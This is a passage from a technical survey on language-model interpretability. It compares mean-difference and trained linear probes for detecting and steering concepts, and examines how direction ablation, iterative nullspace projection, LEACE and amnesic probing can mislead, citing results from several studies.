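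The worst-case theorem assumes that the model reads the concept from the activation with a linear function, which the proof cannot establish. In the middle layers this is at best an approximation, since later layers respond nonlinearly. The approximation may be good for a small push, but the right β can change between inputs or as the push gets larger. In the Othello network, a push towards "mine" makes a disc black on one turn and white on the next, so no fixed push along that direction could reliably turn discs black.

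## Reading and steering: the mean difference against a trained probe

The main alternative to a mean-difference probe is a trained probe fitted to the same examples. In experiments from 2023 to 2026, trained probes usually detected concepts about as well as the mean difference, and sometimes far better. But steering along the mean difference usually changed the model's behaviour more than steering along the trained probe's direction. Simple algebra explains why detection and steering favour different directions. The size of the gap in steering effect is less certain, because it depends on how strongly researchers steer along each direction.

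### Scoring, steering and interchange

For an activation h and a direction w of length 1, the detection score is w·h. Steering replaces the activation with

h + a|h|w

where |h| is the activation's length and a is the strength, so a = 0.1 gives a push one tenth as long as the activation.

An interchange intervention takes the size of the push from a second input. The investigator runs the model on a base input and a source input, then gives the base activation the source's value along w:

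h_base + (w·h_source − w·h_base)w

Suppose the base input names someone born in the 1920s and the source input names someone born in the 1980s. If the model uses w to represent birth year, replacing the base activation's component along w with the source's should move the model's answer for the base person towards the 1980s. This changes the activation by exactly the difference between the two inputs along w, so the change is tiny if activations hardly vary in that direction.

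Steering has no natural scale of this kind, which makes results hard to compare. Pushes of equal length can disturb the model by very different amounts. For example, a push along direction A might raise the log-odds of the target answer by 2, while an equally long push along direction B raises them by 1. But the push along A might also do four times as much damage to the model's predictions on unrelated text.

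Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measure this side effect as

K = average over neutral sentences x of KL(p₀(·|x) ‖ p_T(·|x))

where p₀ and p_T are the model's next-token probabilities without and with steering. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. For small pushes, K grows with the square of the strength, while the effect on the target answer grows roughly in proportion to the strength. In the example, the investigator can therefore double the push along B before it reaches A's K, and the two directions then work about equally well. Comparing directions at equal K stops one from winning merely by disrupting the model more. It equalises the disruption only on the neutral sentences, though, and the disruption on the task itself may still differ.

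### Why the best detector points elsewhere

Suppose a concept raises the first of an activation's two numbers by 1 on average and leaves the second unchanged, so the mean difference is δ = (1, 0). Within each class, the activations vary with covariance matrix

Σ = [[4.1, 4], [4, 4.1]]

Each number has a variance of 4.1, and their correlation is 4/4.1, or about 0.98, so they share nearly all of their noise.

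The mean-difference probe uses only the first number. Its class means are 1 apart and its standard deviation is √4.1 ≈ 2.02, so the means are d′ = 0.49 standard deviations apart. For Gaussian noise, the AUROC is Φ(d′/√2) = 0.64, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. But the second number nearly equals the noise in the first, so subtracting it keeps the gap of 1 between the means and reduces the variance to 4.1 + 4.1 − 2 × 4 = 0.2. This raises d′ to 2.24 and the AUROC to 0.94.

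The Fisher discriminant is the best combination of this kind. It maximises the squared gap between the class means divided by the variance within the classes:

(w·δ)² / (wᵀΣw)

The change of coordinates u = Σ^(1/2)w makes the noise equal in all directions. The ratio becomes (u·Σ^(−1/2)δ)²/|u|², which is largest when u is parallel to Σ^(−1/2)δ. In the original coordinates, this gives w ∝ Σ⁻¹δ. In the example, w points along (4.1, −4) and has an AUROC of 0.944. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no score, linear or nonlinear, has a higher AUROC, and logistic regression finds the same direction given unlimited data.

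Someone who tried only the mean difference would conclude from its score of 0.64 that this layer barely represents the concept, even though another linear function of the same activation detects it well.

The discriminant gives the second number almost as much weight as the first only to cancel noise, since the two classes have the same average there. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) call the best readout of a concept its filter and the displacement, here the mean difference, its pattern. Haufe and colleagues drew the same distinction in brain imaging in 2014. Multiplying a filter by the covariance matrix recovers the pattern, and here Σ(4.1, −4) = (0.81, 0), which is parallel to δ. The filter and pattern have the same direction for every concept only when the noise is equal in all directions. Otherwise, a trained probe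 can put large weights on parts of the activation that do not represent the concept.

Scaled to length 1, the discriminant is (0.72, −0.70), so adding it to an activation moves the activation by 0.72 in the direction that separates the classes and by 0.70 in one that doesn't. This push also covers about three standard deviations of the natural variation along the discriminant, so the result is unlike most real activations. Whether the discriminant steers worse than the mean difference depends on the later layers. If they respond only to the first number, the mean difference has 1.4 times the effect of the discriminant, but the reverse is true if they subtract the second number to remove noise, as the discriminant does. The worst-case theorem guarantees that the mean difference pushes the right way in both cases, but only experiments can show which direction has the larger effect.

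### From the discriminant to the mean difference

A single formula connects the two directions:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

Here I is the identity matrix. At λ = 0 this is the Fisher discriminant. As λ grows, λI swamps Σ and the direction turns towards δ. It is convenient to measure λ in units of τ, the average variance per dimension, which is 4.1 in the example:

| λ | Direction, scaled to length 1 | AUROC |
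|---|---|---|
| 0 (Fisher discriminant) | (0.72, −0.70) | 0.94 |
| 0.1τ | (0.75, −0.66) | 0.93 |
| τ | (0.90, −0.44) | 0.74 |
| 10τ | (1.00, −0.09) | 0.65 |
| Infinite (mean difference) | (1, 0) | 0.64 |

If later layers respond only to the first number, the first entry of each direction is also its steering effect per unit of length. Steering therefore improves down the table as detection gets worse.

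In a real model, λ has a second purpose. An activation has thousands of dimensions, usually more than the number of examples, so the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse. Adding λI makes it invertible and limits the influence of poorly estimated directions. The best probe on real data therefore tends to have a moderate λ, unlike in the example, where the covariance is known exactly.

Ridge regression produces the same family. It predicts a label y from h by minimising the average squared error plus a penalty of λ|w|², which gives w = (Σ_total + λI)⁻¹cov(h, y). For a label of 0 or 1, with a share p of ones, the two ingredients are

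- cov(h, y) = p(1 − p)δ
- Σ_total = Σ + p(1 − p)δδᵀ

With M = Σ + λI, (M + cδδᵀ)⁻¹δ equals M⁻¹δ divided by 1 + cδᵀM⁻¹δ, so the extra term in Σ_total changes the length of the solution but not its direction. A ridge probe for a binary concept therefore points along w_λ, and under a heavy enough penalty it becomes a mean-difference probe. Choosing between the two methods therefore largely means choosing how strongly to regularise.

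Fel and colleagues used a similar family of directions to find out which one an image classifier depends on. In their training photographs, every water bird appeared over water and every land bird over land, so a classifier could succeed using only the background. They trained classifiers on a frozen image model, with a penalty for depending on a chosen background direction. Penalising the Fisher discriminant gave an accuracy of only 61–63% on the worst combination of bird and background. They attribute this to the discriminant covering directions in which activations barely vary, so the classifier can still use the background through other directions. Accuracy rose quickly as the penalised direction moved towards the mean difference and levelled off around it. It fell again as the direction moved on towards the one with the greatest overall variance.

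### The truth interventions and the length of a push

The comparison in language models goes back to Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They first looked for where LLaMA-2 models store whether a simple statement, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China", is true. They took a prompt that ended in a false statement, replaced one activation at a time with the matching one from a prompt that ended in a true statement, and recorded how much the model's answer changed. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one influential group of activations was over the statement's final word and full stop.

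They then steered these activations while the model judged whether translations of Spanish words were true. The directions came from statements on other subjects, including the locations of cities. Adding a direction should make false translations seem true, and subtracting it should make true ones seem false. On the scale below, 0 means no change, and 1 means the model became as confident in the wrong verdict as it normally is in the right one.

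| Model and examples | Logistic regression: false to true | Mean difference: false to true | Logistic regression: true to false | Mean difference: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| 13B, cities and negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| 70B, cities | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 70B, cities and negations | 0.61 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The probes classified the translations about equally accurately, so their accuracy did not predict the gap in the smaller model. The gap was much narrower in the larger model, where logistic regression was slightly better at making true statements seem false.

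Part of the gap may come from the length of the push. Marks and Tegmark scaled each push to move the probe's score from its average on false statements to its average on true ones. For a unit direction w at an angle θ to δ, the push has length w·δ = |δ| cos θ, while the push along the mean difference has the full length |δ|. At 60°, the trained probe's push is half as long and moves the activation only a quarter as far along δ. The experiment shows that the mean difference is an effective steering direction, but not how the two directions would compare if their side effects were equal.

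Success at steering doesn't establish which concept a direction represents. As a control, the study used the mean difference between likely and unlikely endings of nonfactual text, which had nothing to do with truth. This direction still scored 0.70 at making false translations seem true in the 13B model, although the same kind of direction classified truth poorly across the data sets. Marks and Tegmark suggest that it steered well because true translations are also much more probable as text than false ones (the correlation is 0.95).

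### What "optimal" means in the case for the mean difference

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that the mean difference is the optimal steering vector under a particular definition. Take pairs of activations, h₊ with the behaviour and h₋ without it, and look for the one vector v that brings h₋ + v closest to h₊ on average. If D is the difference h₊ − h₋, with mean δ, the expected squared distance splits into two parts:

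E|D − v|² = E|D − δ|² + |δ − v|²

Only the second part depends on v, and it is zero when v = δ.

The proof is correct, but it concerns distances between activations, not the model's output. It weights every coordinate equally, whether or not later layers use it. No choice of v reduces the first part, which measures how much the pairs differ from one another. If they differ a lot, even the best single vector can be poor.

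Im and Li also compared vectors on seven behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. On multiple-choice questions, the mean difference raised the probability of the target answer the most for all seven. For refusal, that probability reached 88% with the mean difference and 79% with a vector from a trained classifier. On open-ended questions, the classifier's vector had the larger effect for three of the seven. Vector length is a confound here too. For the behaviour they plotted, the classifier's vector pointed in a similar direction to the mean difference but was much shorter, and they multiplied each vector by at most 3.

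Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *AXBENCH* by tuning the steering strength separately for each method and concept. Their benchmark covers 500 concepts in two Gemma-2 models. They tried 14 strengths, picked the best on half of the test instructions and reported results on the other half. Another language model gave each response three grades from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The grades were combined with a harmonic mean, so steering that produced the concept but garbled the text scored low.

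The mean difference and the trained probe detected concepts about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.942 and 0.940. At steering, the mean difference scored 0.239 and the trained probe 0.098. Prompting the model to include the concept scored 0.894, so neither vector controlled the model well.

The tie at detection may not hold for subtler concepts. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, which suggests the examples were easy to tell apart. On the same benchmark, the mean difference was not the best single direction for steering. Wu and colleagues trained another direction both to detect the concept and to make the model produce text containing it. They applied it in the same way, by adding a multiple of one vector, and it scored 0.543. So when steering along the mean difference has little effect, another direction in the same layer may have a larger one.

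### Detection and steering at equal side effects

Sadeghi and Becker measured detection and steering along the whole family, holding the side effect K fixed for steering. They studied truthfulness, using true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions, and sentiment, using Yelp reviews. Their models were LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B.

In all six combinations of model and concept, detection was best with λ between τ and 3τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on held-out examples. The mean difference, computed from the same examples, scored only 0.60 to 0.89. Steering was best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference. A further sweep tested ten layers in each model, and in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were, though the two ranges overlapped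 in four of these.

For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ was excellent for detection but weak for steering, with only 21–64% of the mean difference's effect. The assumption that only the part of a push along δ changes the behaviour explains most of this weakness. The probe directions had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with δ, and the limit on side effects allowed pushes only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as along δ. Multiplying the two gives a predicted effect of 38% in LLaMA and 33% in Qwen, where the measured effects were 21% and 25%. For Gemma, the prediction of 33% was too low, as the measured effect was 64%. The mean difference in Gemma has a large component that contributes to neither detection nor steering, which lowers its cosines with the probe directions.

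Sentiment was an exception. The best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction steered 27–56% better. Much of this seems to be because the directions came from the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts consisted of the first 24 words and the phrase "Overall, the experience was". When Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from those same prompts, the intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank from 56% to 31% in Qwen. The direction at λ = τ dropped to 22–54% of the mean difference's effect.

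Matching the texts had the opposite result for truthfulness in Gemma. The mean difference's effect fell to about a third of its earlier value, and an intermediate direction did nearly twice as well. So the best steering direction depends on the texts, and it also changed with the layer and with how the push was applied. The gap between the best probe and the best steering direction varied much less.

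For someone building a probe, this suggests computing both ends of the family, a regularised discriminant and the mean difference, from the same examples. The discriminant better indicates whether a linear function can read the concept, and the mean difference is a sensible first choice for steering. If the mean difference steers weakly, a few intermediate values of λ are worth trying on held-out data.

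Reading and steering also differ in how well they transfer between models. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit linear maps between the activations of each pair of models. They transferred steering vectors with the forward map, treating them as displacements, and probes with the transpose of the reverse map, treating them as readouts. Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the receiving model's own above-chance AUROC, while transferred mean differences kept 44–93% of its own steering effect. The steering percentage was lower in 11 of 12 cases. The percentages are only roughly comparable because AUROC compresses differences near its maximum, and some of the loss may come from the maps.

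### Regression probes that decode well and steer badly

Ordinary least squares, or regression with no penalty, is the opposite extreme from the mean difference. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows how least squares can produce a probe that decodes a feature accurately from a direction that has almost no effect on the model's output.

They express activations in terms of principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Ridge regression then gives each component a weight of

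cov / (σ² + λ)

where cov is the component's covariance with the target and σ² is its variance. Take 8,000 examples and a target with a standard deviation of 1. A useful component with a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.5 with the target has a covariance of 1, so without a penalty its weight is 1/4. An unrelated component still has a small covariance by chance, typically σ/√8,000. If its standard deviation is 0.01, this is only about 0.0001, but dividing by a variance of 0.0001 gives a weight of about 1.1, more than four times that of the useful component. With λ = 1, the weights become 0.2 and 0.0001.

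Emneby and colleagues tested this on birth years in Llama-2-7B. They used prompts of the form "{name} was born in 19" and swapped the activations' component along one direction between prompts about people born in different decades. They compared ordinary least squares with the ridge probe that worked best in these interchange interventions. Their reference was distributed alignment search, which trains a direction directly on the results of such interventions, regardless of how well that direction decodes birth year.

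| Direction | Decoding error | Error after interchange | Variance along direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 |
| Ridge regression | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 |

The error of 13.7 is the same as with no intervention. The ridge probe roughly halved this error and lay 26° from the reference direction, while the least-squares probe lay 85° from it. The table shows decoding errors on the examples used for fitting. On held-out examples, the least-squares probe's error rose to 0.38, compared with 0.28 for the ridge probe, so ordinary validation would have revealed the problem in this case.

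It would not have done so in their second experiment, on a small transformer that predicts sequences from a process with three hidden states. The least-squares probe's error on held-out sequences was about a tenth of the ridge probe's, but steering along its directions had virtually no effect. More than 90% of the least-squares probe's squared weight was on one component with almost no variance.

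Both tests used very short pushes along the least-squares directions, because activations hardly vary along them. In Llama, the standard deviation along the least-squares direction was about a thirteenth of that along the ridge direction. The tests therefore show that natural variation along these directions does not drive the output, but they don't show what pushes matched for side effects would do. A separate search within the 100 components that the Llama probe weighted most heavily also found no effective direction, but that search used interchange as well.

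In both models, the intervention error fell as the regularisation penalty grew and then rose again. Because birth year is a continuous target, a very heavy penalty brings the probe close to the direction of covariance with birth year, the counterpart of the mean difference. As with some of the sentiment results, a lighter penalty gave the most effective direction. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by its effect in interventions, because choosing it by decoding accuracy can favour a direction that the model does not use.

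### Effects that differ between examples

All of these comparisons report averages, which can hide large effects in opposite directions. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, added mean differences to the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat for 36 behaviours and checked each test question separately. The average effect was in the intended direction, but for about a third of the questions, steering made the target answer less likely relative to the alternative. This share ranged from 3% for the most reliable behaviour to 50% for the least reliable.

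As in Braun's 2026 study, behaviours were easier to steer when the differences for individual pairs pointed the same way. This agreement relates to the part of Im and Li's error that no single vector can remove. A second predictor was d′ along the mean difference, which measures how far apart the two classes are relative to their spread. An investigator can compute both predictors before steering, and a low value is a reason to expect mixed effects, although the evidence comes from one model and multiple-choice questions.

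The effect of steering also depends on the model's initial answer. When Im and Li looked separately at questions where the model already preferred the target answer, the mean difference lowered that answer's average probability for all seven behaviours, by 7 to 53 percentage points, while the classifier's vector raised it by 1 to 12. The mean difference still had the best overall result on multiple-choice questions because it helped so much where the model did not already prefer the target answer. Im and Li attribute the drop to the vector's objective, which is to move examples without the behaviour to where examples with it lie, and which does not include the effect on examples already there.

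The effect of steering also depends on how consistently the model gives its answer. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards saying "I don't know" on factual questions they had answered wrongly. Where a model had given varying answers when asked repeatedly, the share of abstentions rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma. Where it had mostly repeated the same wrong answer, the share rose by only 5, 4 and 2 points. A random direction with the same side effect also shifted the uncertain answers, by 7, 9 and 1 points. The same vector could therefore appear to have a large effect or almost none, depending on which questions the investigator tested.

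## Deleting a direction and finding no effect

Researchers often use ablation to test whether a model needs the information that a probe has found. If ŵ is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, ablation changes each activation h to

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

Researchers usually conclude that a model depends on a feature if ablating the feature's direction makes the model much worse at its task, and that it doesn't use the feature if it does as well as before. Both conclusions assume that the ablation removed the information from the layer. This is often false for a trained probe's direction, and true only in a narrower sense for a mean-difference direction, where the information can still remain elsewhere in the model.

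### Ablating a trained probe's direction

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) illustrates the problem with an activation that stores a binary feature y twice, as (y, y). A trained probe can read y from the first number alone, using the direction (1, 0). Ablating that direction gives (0, y). The original probe now fails, but a new probe fitted to the ablated activations can read y from the second number. If the model's later layers also use the second number, the ablation doesn't change the model's behaviour, although the model depends on y. Performance collapses if they use the first number instead, even though y is still in the activation.

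This can happen even when the probe gives the second copy some weight. Suppose y is 1 or −1 and the copies have independent noise, with variance 0.1 in the first and 1 in the second. The Fisher discriminant gives the cleaner copy ten times as much weight, so it points along (10, 1), and its AUROC is essentially 1. After that direction is ablated, a new probe still reaches 0.90.

Jiang looked for this effect in small networks trained on three tasks:

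- Parity: the network reads a string of zeros and ones and reports at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd.
- Permutations: each input symbol reorders three objects, and the network keeps track of the combined reordering, which has six possible values.
- Brackets: the network reports how many brackets are open at each position, from 0 to 10.

Each network had four layers and used one of five designs: the transformer, two versions of Mamba (which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention), and two older recurrent designs, the LSTM and the GRU. Four training runs for each combination of task and design produced 60 networks.

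Ablating the probe's direction barely changed what a new probe could read. For Mamba on parity, probe accuracy went from 0.987 to 0.988, and for the transformer on brackets it stayed at 1.000. Accuracy stayed within 0.02 of its starting value in 58 of the 60 networks. Probes for more than two classes use several directions, and removing all of them did not erase the information either.

The ablation's effect on task accuracy did not reliably show whether the network needed the feature. On brackets, the ablation reduced accuracy by close to a third, even though a new probe could read the bracket depth as well as before. On parity and permutations, it reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%. Those networks must still use parity and the combined permutation, because the probed feature was the answer itself and the probes worked best at the last layer, from which the output head computes the answer.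 The usual inference from such a small drop, that the networks don't use these features, is therefore wrong here.

An appendix to the paper reports larger drops on parity from ablating a single direction, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, which conflict with the range in the main text. The discrepancy affects how misleading the single ablation was, but not the finding that a new probe recovers the information.

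### Repeating the ablation

Iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, extends ablation from one direction to many. The investigator fits a linear probe, projects out its direction, fits a new probe to what remains, and repeats until no probe beats chance. They then remove all these directions at once while the model runs. Removing many directions damages the model regardless of what they encode, so the investigator also needs to remove an equal number of random directions for comparison.

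Jiang applied this method with a limit of 100 directions in 128-dimensional layers, and measured the share of above-chance task accuracy that the network lost. A loss of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the network was reduced to guessing. On parity and permutations, the average loss was between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of task and design. Deleting the same number of random directions caused a loss of at most 0.04. The network therefore appeared to depend heavily on features that had looked unused after one ablation.

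But the procedure often reached its limit of 100 directions before it had erased the feature. Probe accuracy fell to chance in every run for only three of the 15 combinations. For the LSTM on parity, a new probe still had an accuracy of 0.86 after the procedure stopped, yet the network had lost 0.965 of its above-chance performance. The random control shows that the removed directions mattered far more than arbitrary ones, but by Jiang's test the drop does not show that the network needed parity, because parity was still readable.

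The tenth combination, Mamba on parity, lost only 0.46 on average and varied widely between runs. In one run, erasing 23 directions brought a new probe down to 0.514, where guessing gives 0.5, but the network still solved the task as well as before. This was the only completed erasure that did not reduce performance. It was at the last layer, so no later layer could have recomputed parity. The nonlinear final normalisation step may have exposed a trace of parity that linear probes cannot read, or the probes may have missed a weak linear trace.

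Brackets were harder to test because the procedure always reached its limit, and removing 100 random directions out of 128 caused a loss of 0.31 to 0.64. The comparison was clearer with 32 directions. The transformer lost 0.83 and the two Mamba designs lost 0.56 and 0.67, while removing random directions from these models caused losses of less than 0.04. Removing random directions still caused losses of 0.28 in the LSTM and 0.14 in the GRU.

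Jiang also fine-tuned two larger pretrained models, Pythia-160M (a transformer) and Mamba-130M, and raised the limit to 256 of 768 directions. On parity, Pythia lost 0.71 and Mamba lost 0.89, compared with 0.02 and 0.01 for random directions. But only 4 of the 16 runs on parity and brackets reached chance, and Pythia lost 0.42 on brackets from random directions alone. Repeated projection gets less practical as models get wider, because a wider layer can hold more copies of the feature, and deleting enough directions to remove them all becomes destructive.

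### The best layer for reading and the most damaging layer

A common way to locate a feature is to ablate one direction at each layer in turn. Jiang did this for the pretrained models on brackets and compared the results with probe accuracy. The drops are averages over four runs, as a percentage of above-chance accuracy:

| Model | Layer with the best probe | Drop there | Most damaging layer | Drop there |
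|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 18.6% | 7 | 30.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 22 | 3.8% | 9 | 21.2% |
| Mamba-130M | 23 | 0.7% | 19 | 46.3% |

The probes were about 99% accurate at their best layers, but the ablation did the most damage several layers earlier. Testing only the layer where the probe was most accurate would have shown almost no effect in Mamba. The sizes of the largest drops are uncertain, with standard deviations of 19 to 23 percentage points between runs. They also come from single ablations, so they show where a network is sensitive to losing one direction but don't show where it needs the feature.

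For Mamba on parity, ablating a single direction had no clear effect at any layer. But when Jiang replaced the whole activation at one token in the second-to-last layer with the activation from an input that had the other answer, the output moved 97.5% of the way to that answer. The activation therefore carried nearly everything the output depended on, but no single probe direction did.

Some near-zero results had simpler causes. Jiang fitted the probes to activations rescaled to equal variance, and converting a probe back to the original scale increases its weights on coordinates that barely vary. In the last layer of pretrained Mamba, activations varied no more along the parity probe's direction than along a random one, so the ablation removed very little. Emneby and colleagues' least-squares probes had the same problem. In the four-layer Mamba, several layers tied with perfect bracket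 probes, so the "best" layer changed from run to run. The loss was 0.12 to 0.14 at one of the tied layers and zero at the next.

### Ablating the mean difference

A mean-difference direction avoids the problem of duplicate copies within an activation. In the (y, y) example with y = ±1, the class means are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so δ = (2, 2). Projecting out this direction removes both copies and leaves (0, 0). With the unequal noise added, the projection leaves only half the difference between the two noise terms, which contains no information about y.

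The same holds for any number of copies. If δ̂ is δ scaled to length 1, the difference between the class means after the projection is

δ − (δ·δ̂)δ̂ = 0

Deleting the mean-difference direction makes the class means equal, so no linear probe can beat a constant guess in expected loss on that population at that site. *LEACE* notes that this guarantee covers mean projection, an existing erasure method that deletes this direction. Parity is binary, so deleting one direction would have been enough in Jiang's networks, where iterative projection removed 66 to 100 on average. The number of directions that iterative projection removes therefore doesn't measure how many dimensions the feature occupies.

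A concept with K classes can need up to K − 1 directions, because the differences among K means span at most that many dimensions, or ten for the 11 bracket depths. Jiang also removed ten directions, but took them from the probe's weights, which don't necessarily span the differences between the means. Equal means also don't show that a behaviour depends on only one direction. For example, researchers first linked refusal to one direction and later to several.

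Projecting out δ̂ is not the gentlest way to equalise the means. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, changes the activations as little as possible on average. For a binary concept, its formula reduces to

h′ = h − [g·(h − μ) / (g·δ)] δ

where μ is the overall mean and g is the Fisher discriminant, Σ⁻¹δ. It measures the concept with the best linear detector and subtracts the result along the mean difference. In the earlier example of correlated noise, with δ = (1, 0), mean projection erases the first number completely. LEACE replaces it with the best linear prediction from the second number, which keeps most of the variation unrelated to the concept. With classes of equal size, the average squared change is about 0.45, compared with 4.35 for a projection that sets the first number to its overall mean.

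The value the component is set to also matters. The basic ablation formula sets it to zero, which may be far from any normal value. Suppose the two classes average 8 and 10 along the direction. Setting the component to 0 for every input moves both classes far below the lower average, so the ablation also steers the model strongly. Setting it to 9 removes the difference between the classes without that side effect.

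### Estimation error and subgroups

The guarantee applies to the true class means, but the investigator only has estimates. If the estimated direction has a cosine of c with the true one, projecting it out leaves a mean difference of length |δ|√(1 − c²). In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions and a true difference of length 5, 100 examples per class gave a cosine of 0.48. Ablating that estimate leaves 88% of the difference, and a probe trained on enough new data could still reach an AUROC of 0.999. With 1,000 examples per class, the cosine rises to 0.87, but about half the difference remains and the AUROC could still be 0.96. A null result from such an ablation is therefore weak evidence about whether the model uses the feature.

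Refitting a probe detects this problem only on new data. Deleting the direction makes the class means equal on the examples used to compute it, so a fully fitted logistic regression gives all of those examples the same score. He and colleagues therefore warn that an AUROC of 0.5 on those examples is not evidence of erasure.

They also prove a limit that applies even with perfect estimates. Suppose an investigator wants to remove formality from a model that classifies reviews as positive or negative, and formal reviews are more often positive. Let β be the share of formal reviews that are positive minus the share of informal ones that are. If formality were linearly unreadable within both the positive and the negative reviews, the difference between the formal and informal means would be

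β(m₊ − m₋)

where m₊ and m₋ are the mean activations of positive and negative reviews. Making this zero as well requires m₊ = m₋, which removes all linear information about sentiment. So as long as the two labels are associated, ablating formality must either leave it readable among reviews with the same sentiment or destroy the linear signal for the task. In the first case, a null result can be false because the model still has access to formality. In the second, a drop can be false because the ablation removed sentiment. Balancing the examples so that β = 0 avoids the conflict.

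### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues turned iterative projection into a general test of whether a model uses a property. They erased grammatical properties from BERT, an early transformer that predicts words from the text on both sides, and measured how often it still predicted the right word. They compared the result with that of removing the same number of random directions. They also gave the model labels for the erased property and retrained its output layer. If accuracy recovered, losing the property was enough to explain the drop in accuracy.

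Probe accuracy did not predict how much erasing a feature would hurt word prediction. Linear probes detected the starts and ends of phrases with 85% and 83% accuracy, where always guessing the more common answer gives 59%. Yet erasing this information from the last layer raised word-prediction accuracy by 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points. Erasing information about named entities, such as people and places, lowered it from 94% to 83%, while erasing random directions lowered it to 93%.

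The null result for phrase boundaries applied only to the last layer and to inputs in which the word to be predicted was unmasked. When the word was masked, as in BERT's training, erasing phrase-boundary information harmed predictions most around layers 5 to 7. A probe can still read a feature several layers after the model last uses it.

Iterative projection removed hundreds of directions for properties with many classes. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the tests with gentler methods. Iterative projection used 240 to 779 projections per property, while mean projection used one per class, or 12 to 45. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy after each erasure, compared with 94.1% before:

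| Property erased | Iterative projection | Random, same number | Mean projection | Random, same number | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% | 86.8% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% | 71.0% |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% | 90.2% |

For the first two properties, iterative projection did less damage than removing random directions, so the large drops it caused are not evidence that BERT uses those properties. Mean projection and LEACE had smaller effects, but they clearly exceeded their random controls for all three properties. They also erased the properties about as thoroughly as iterative projection did. After mean projection, probe accuracy for grammatical relations fell from 77% to 14%, close to the 11% from always guessing the most common relation. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues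 gave the labels back, accuracy recovered to about 97% for each property.

LEACE did less damage than mean projection in every row, although both methods equalise the class means. The extra damage from mean projection probably comes from removing unrelated information. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues still recommend trying mean projection first because it is simpler and faster, and switching to LEACE if the controls reveal a problem. They also warn that a few extreme activations can distort a class mean, so that the projection removes the wrong direction.

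### Copies elsewhere and later recomputation

Even a complete linear erasure removes information only at the site where it is applied. Attention can bring the information back from another token, and an MLP can recompute it from other features or from what is still encoded nonlinearly in the same activation. In their truth experiments, for instance, Marks and Tegmark intervened on both a statement's final word and its full stop. Ablating a direction at only one of these tokens would leave any information stored at the other.

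Elazar and colleagues measured recovery by erasing broad parts of speech at one layer of BERT and fitting new probes at later layers. When the word was visible, the later probes lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy after erasure in one of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points after erasure in a later layer. When the word was hidden, recovery from early erasure was much worse. After erasure at layer 2, later probes reached only 33–42% accuracy, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common class. A likely explanation is that BERT can work out the part of speech from the word itself, which the erasure leaves in place, but cannot do this when the word is hidden.

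The LEACE paper addresses recomputation with concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at every layer. The procedure fits an erasure at the first layer, runs the erased activations through to the next layer, fits a new erasure there, and continues to the last layer. The order matters because each erasure changes the activations that later layers receive. Directions computed from the unmodified model may therefore fail to erase the concept when applied together.

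They used this procedure to remove part-of-speech information from seven models and measured prediction error in bits per byte of text. In LLaMA-7B, the error rose from 0.69 to 1.73, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. In LLaMA-30B, it rose from 0.62 to 1.96. An alternative method that ignores correlations between features, as mean projection does, raised the error in the 7B model to 3.24, which is worse than predicting each token from its frequency alone (2.90). Both methods removed the linear information, so much of the larger effect probably came from damage to other information. The experiment is good evidence that these models rely on parts of speech, but they had not yet tested narrower concepts, which are closer to what most mean-difference probes target.

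In Jayabahu's work on truth probes, one ablation did not meet even the single-site condition. After Jayabahu removed the direction of the probe trained on both allies and rivals, the secret bit remained fully readable from the rest of the activation, so Jayabahu calls the null result uninterpretable rather than negative. Replacing the whole activation showed that the model used something at that site, but the replacement changed the bit, the role, the prompt and the answer together.

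### Self-repair

An ablation can also have a small effect because later parts of the model compensate for it, which researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that disabling one attention layer during factual recall increased another attention layer's effect on the output. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found compensation for individual attention heads in several models and across ordinary text, not just one task. This compensation was noisy, usually incomplete, and varied in size between heads.

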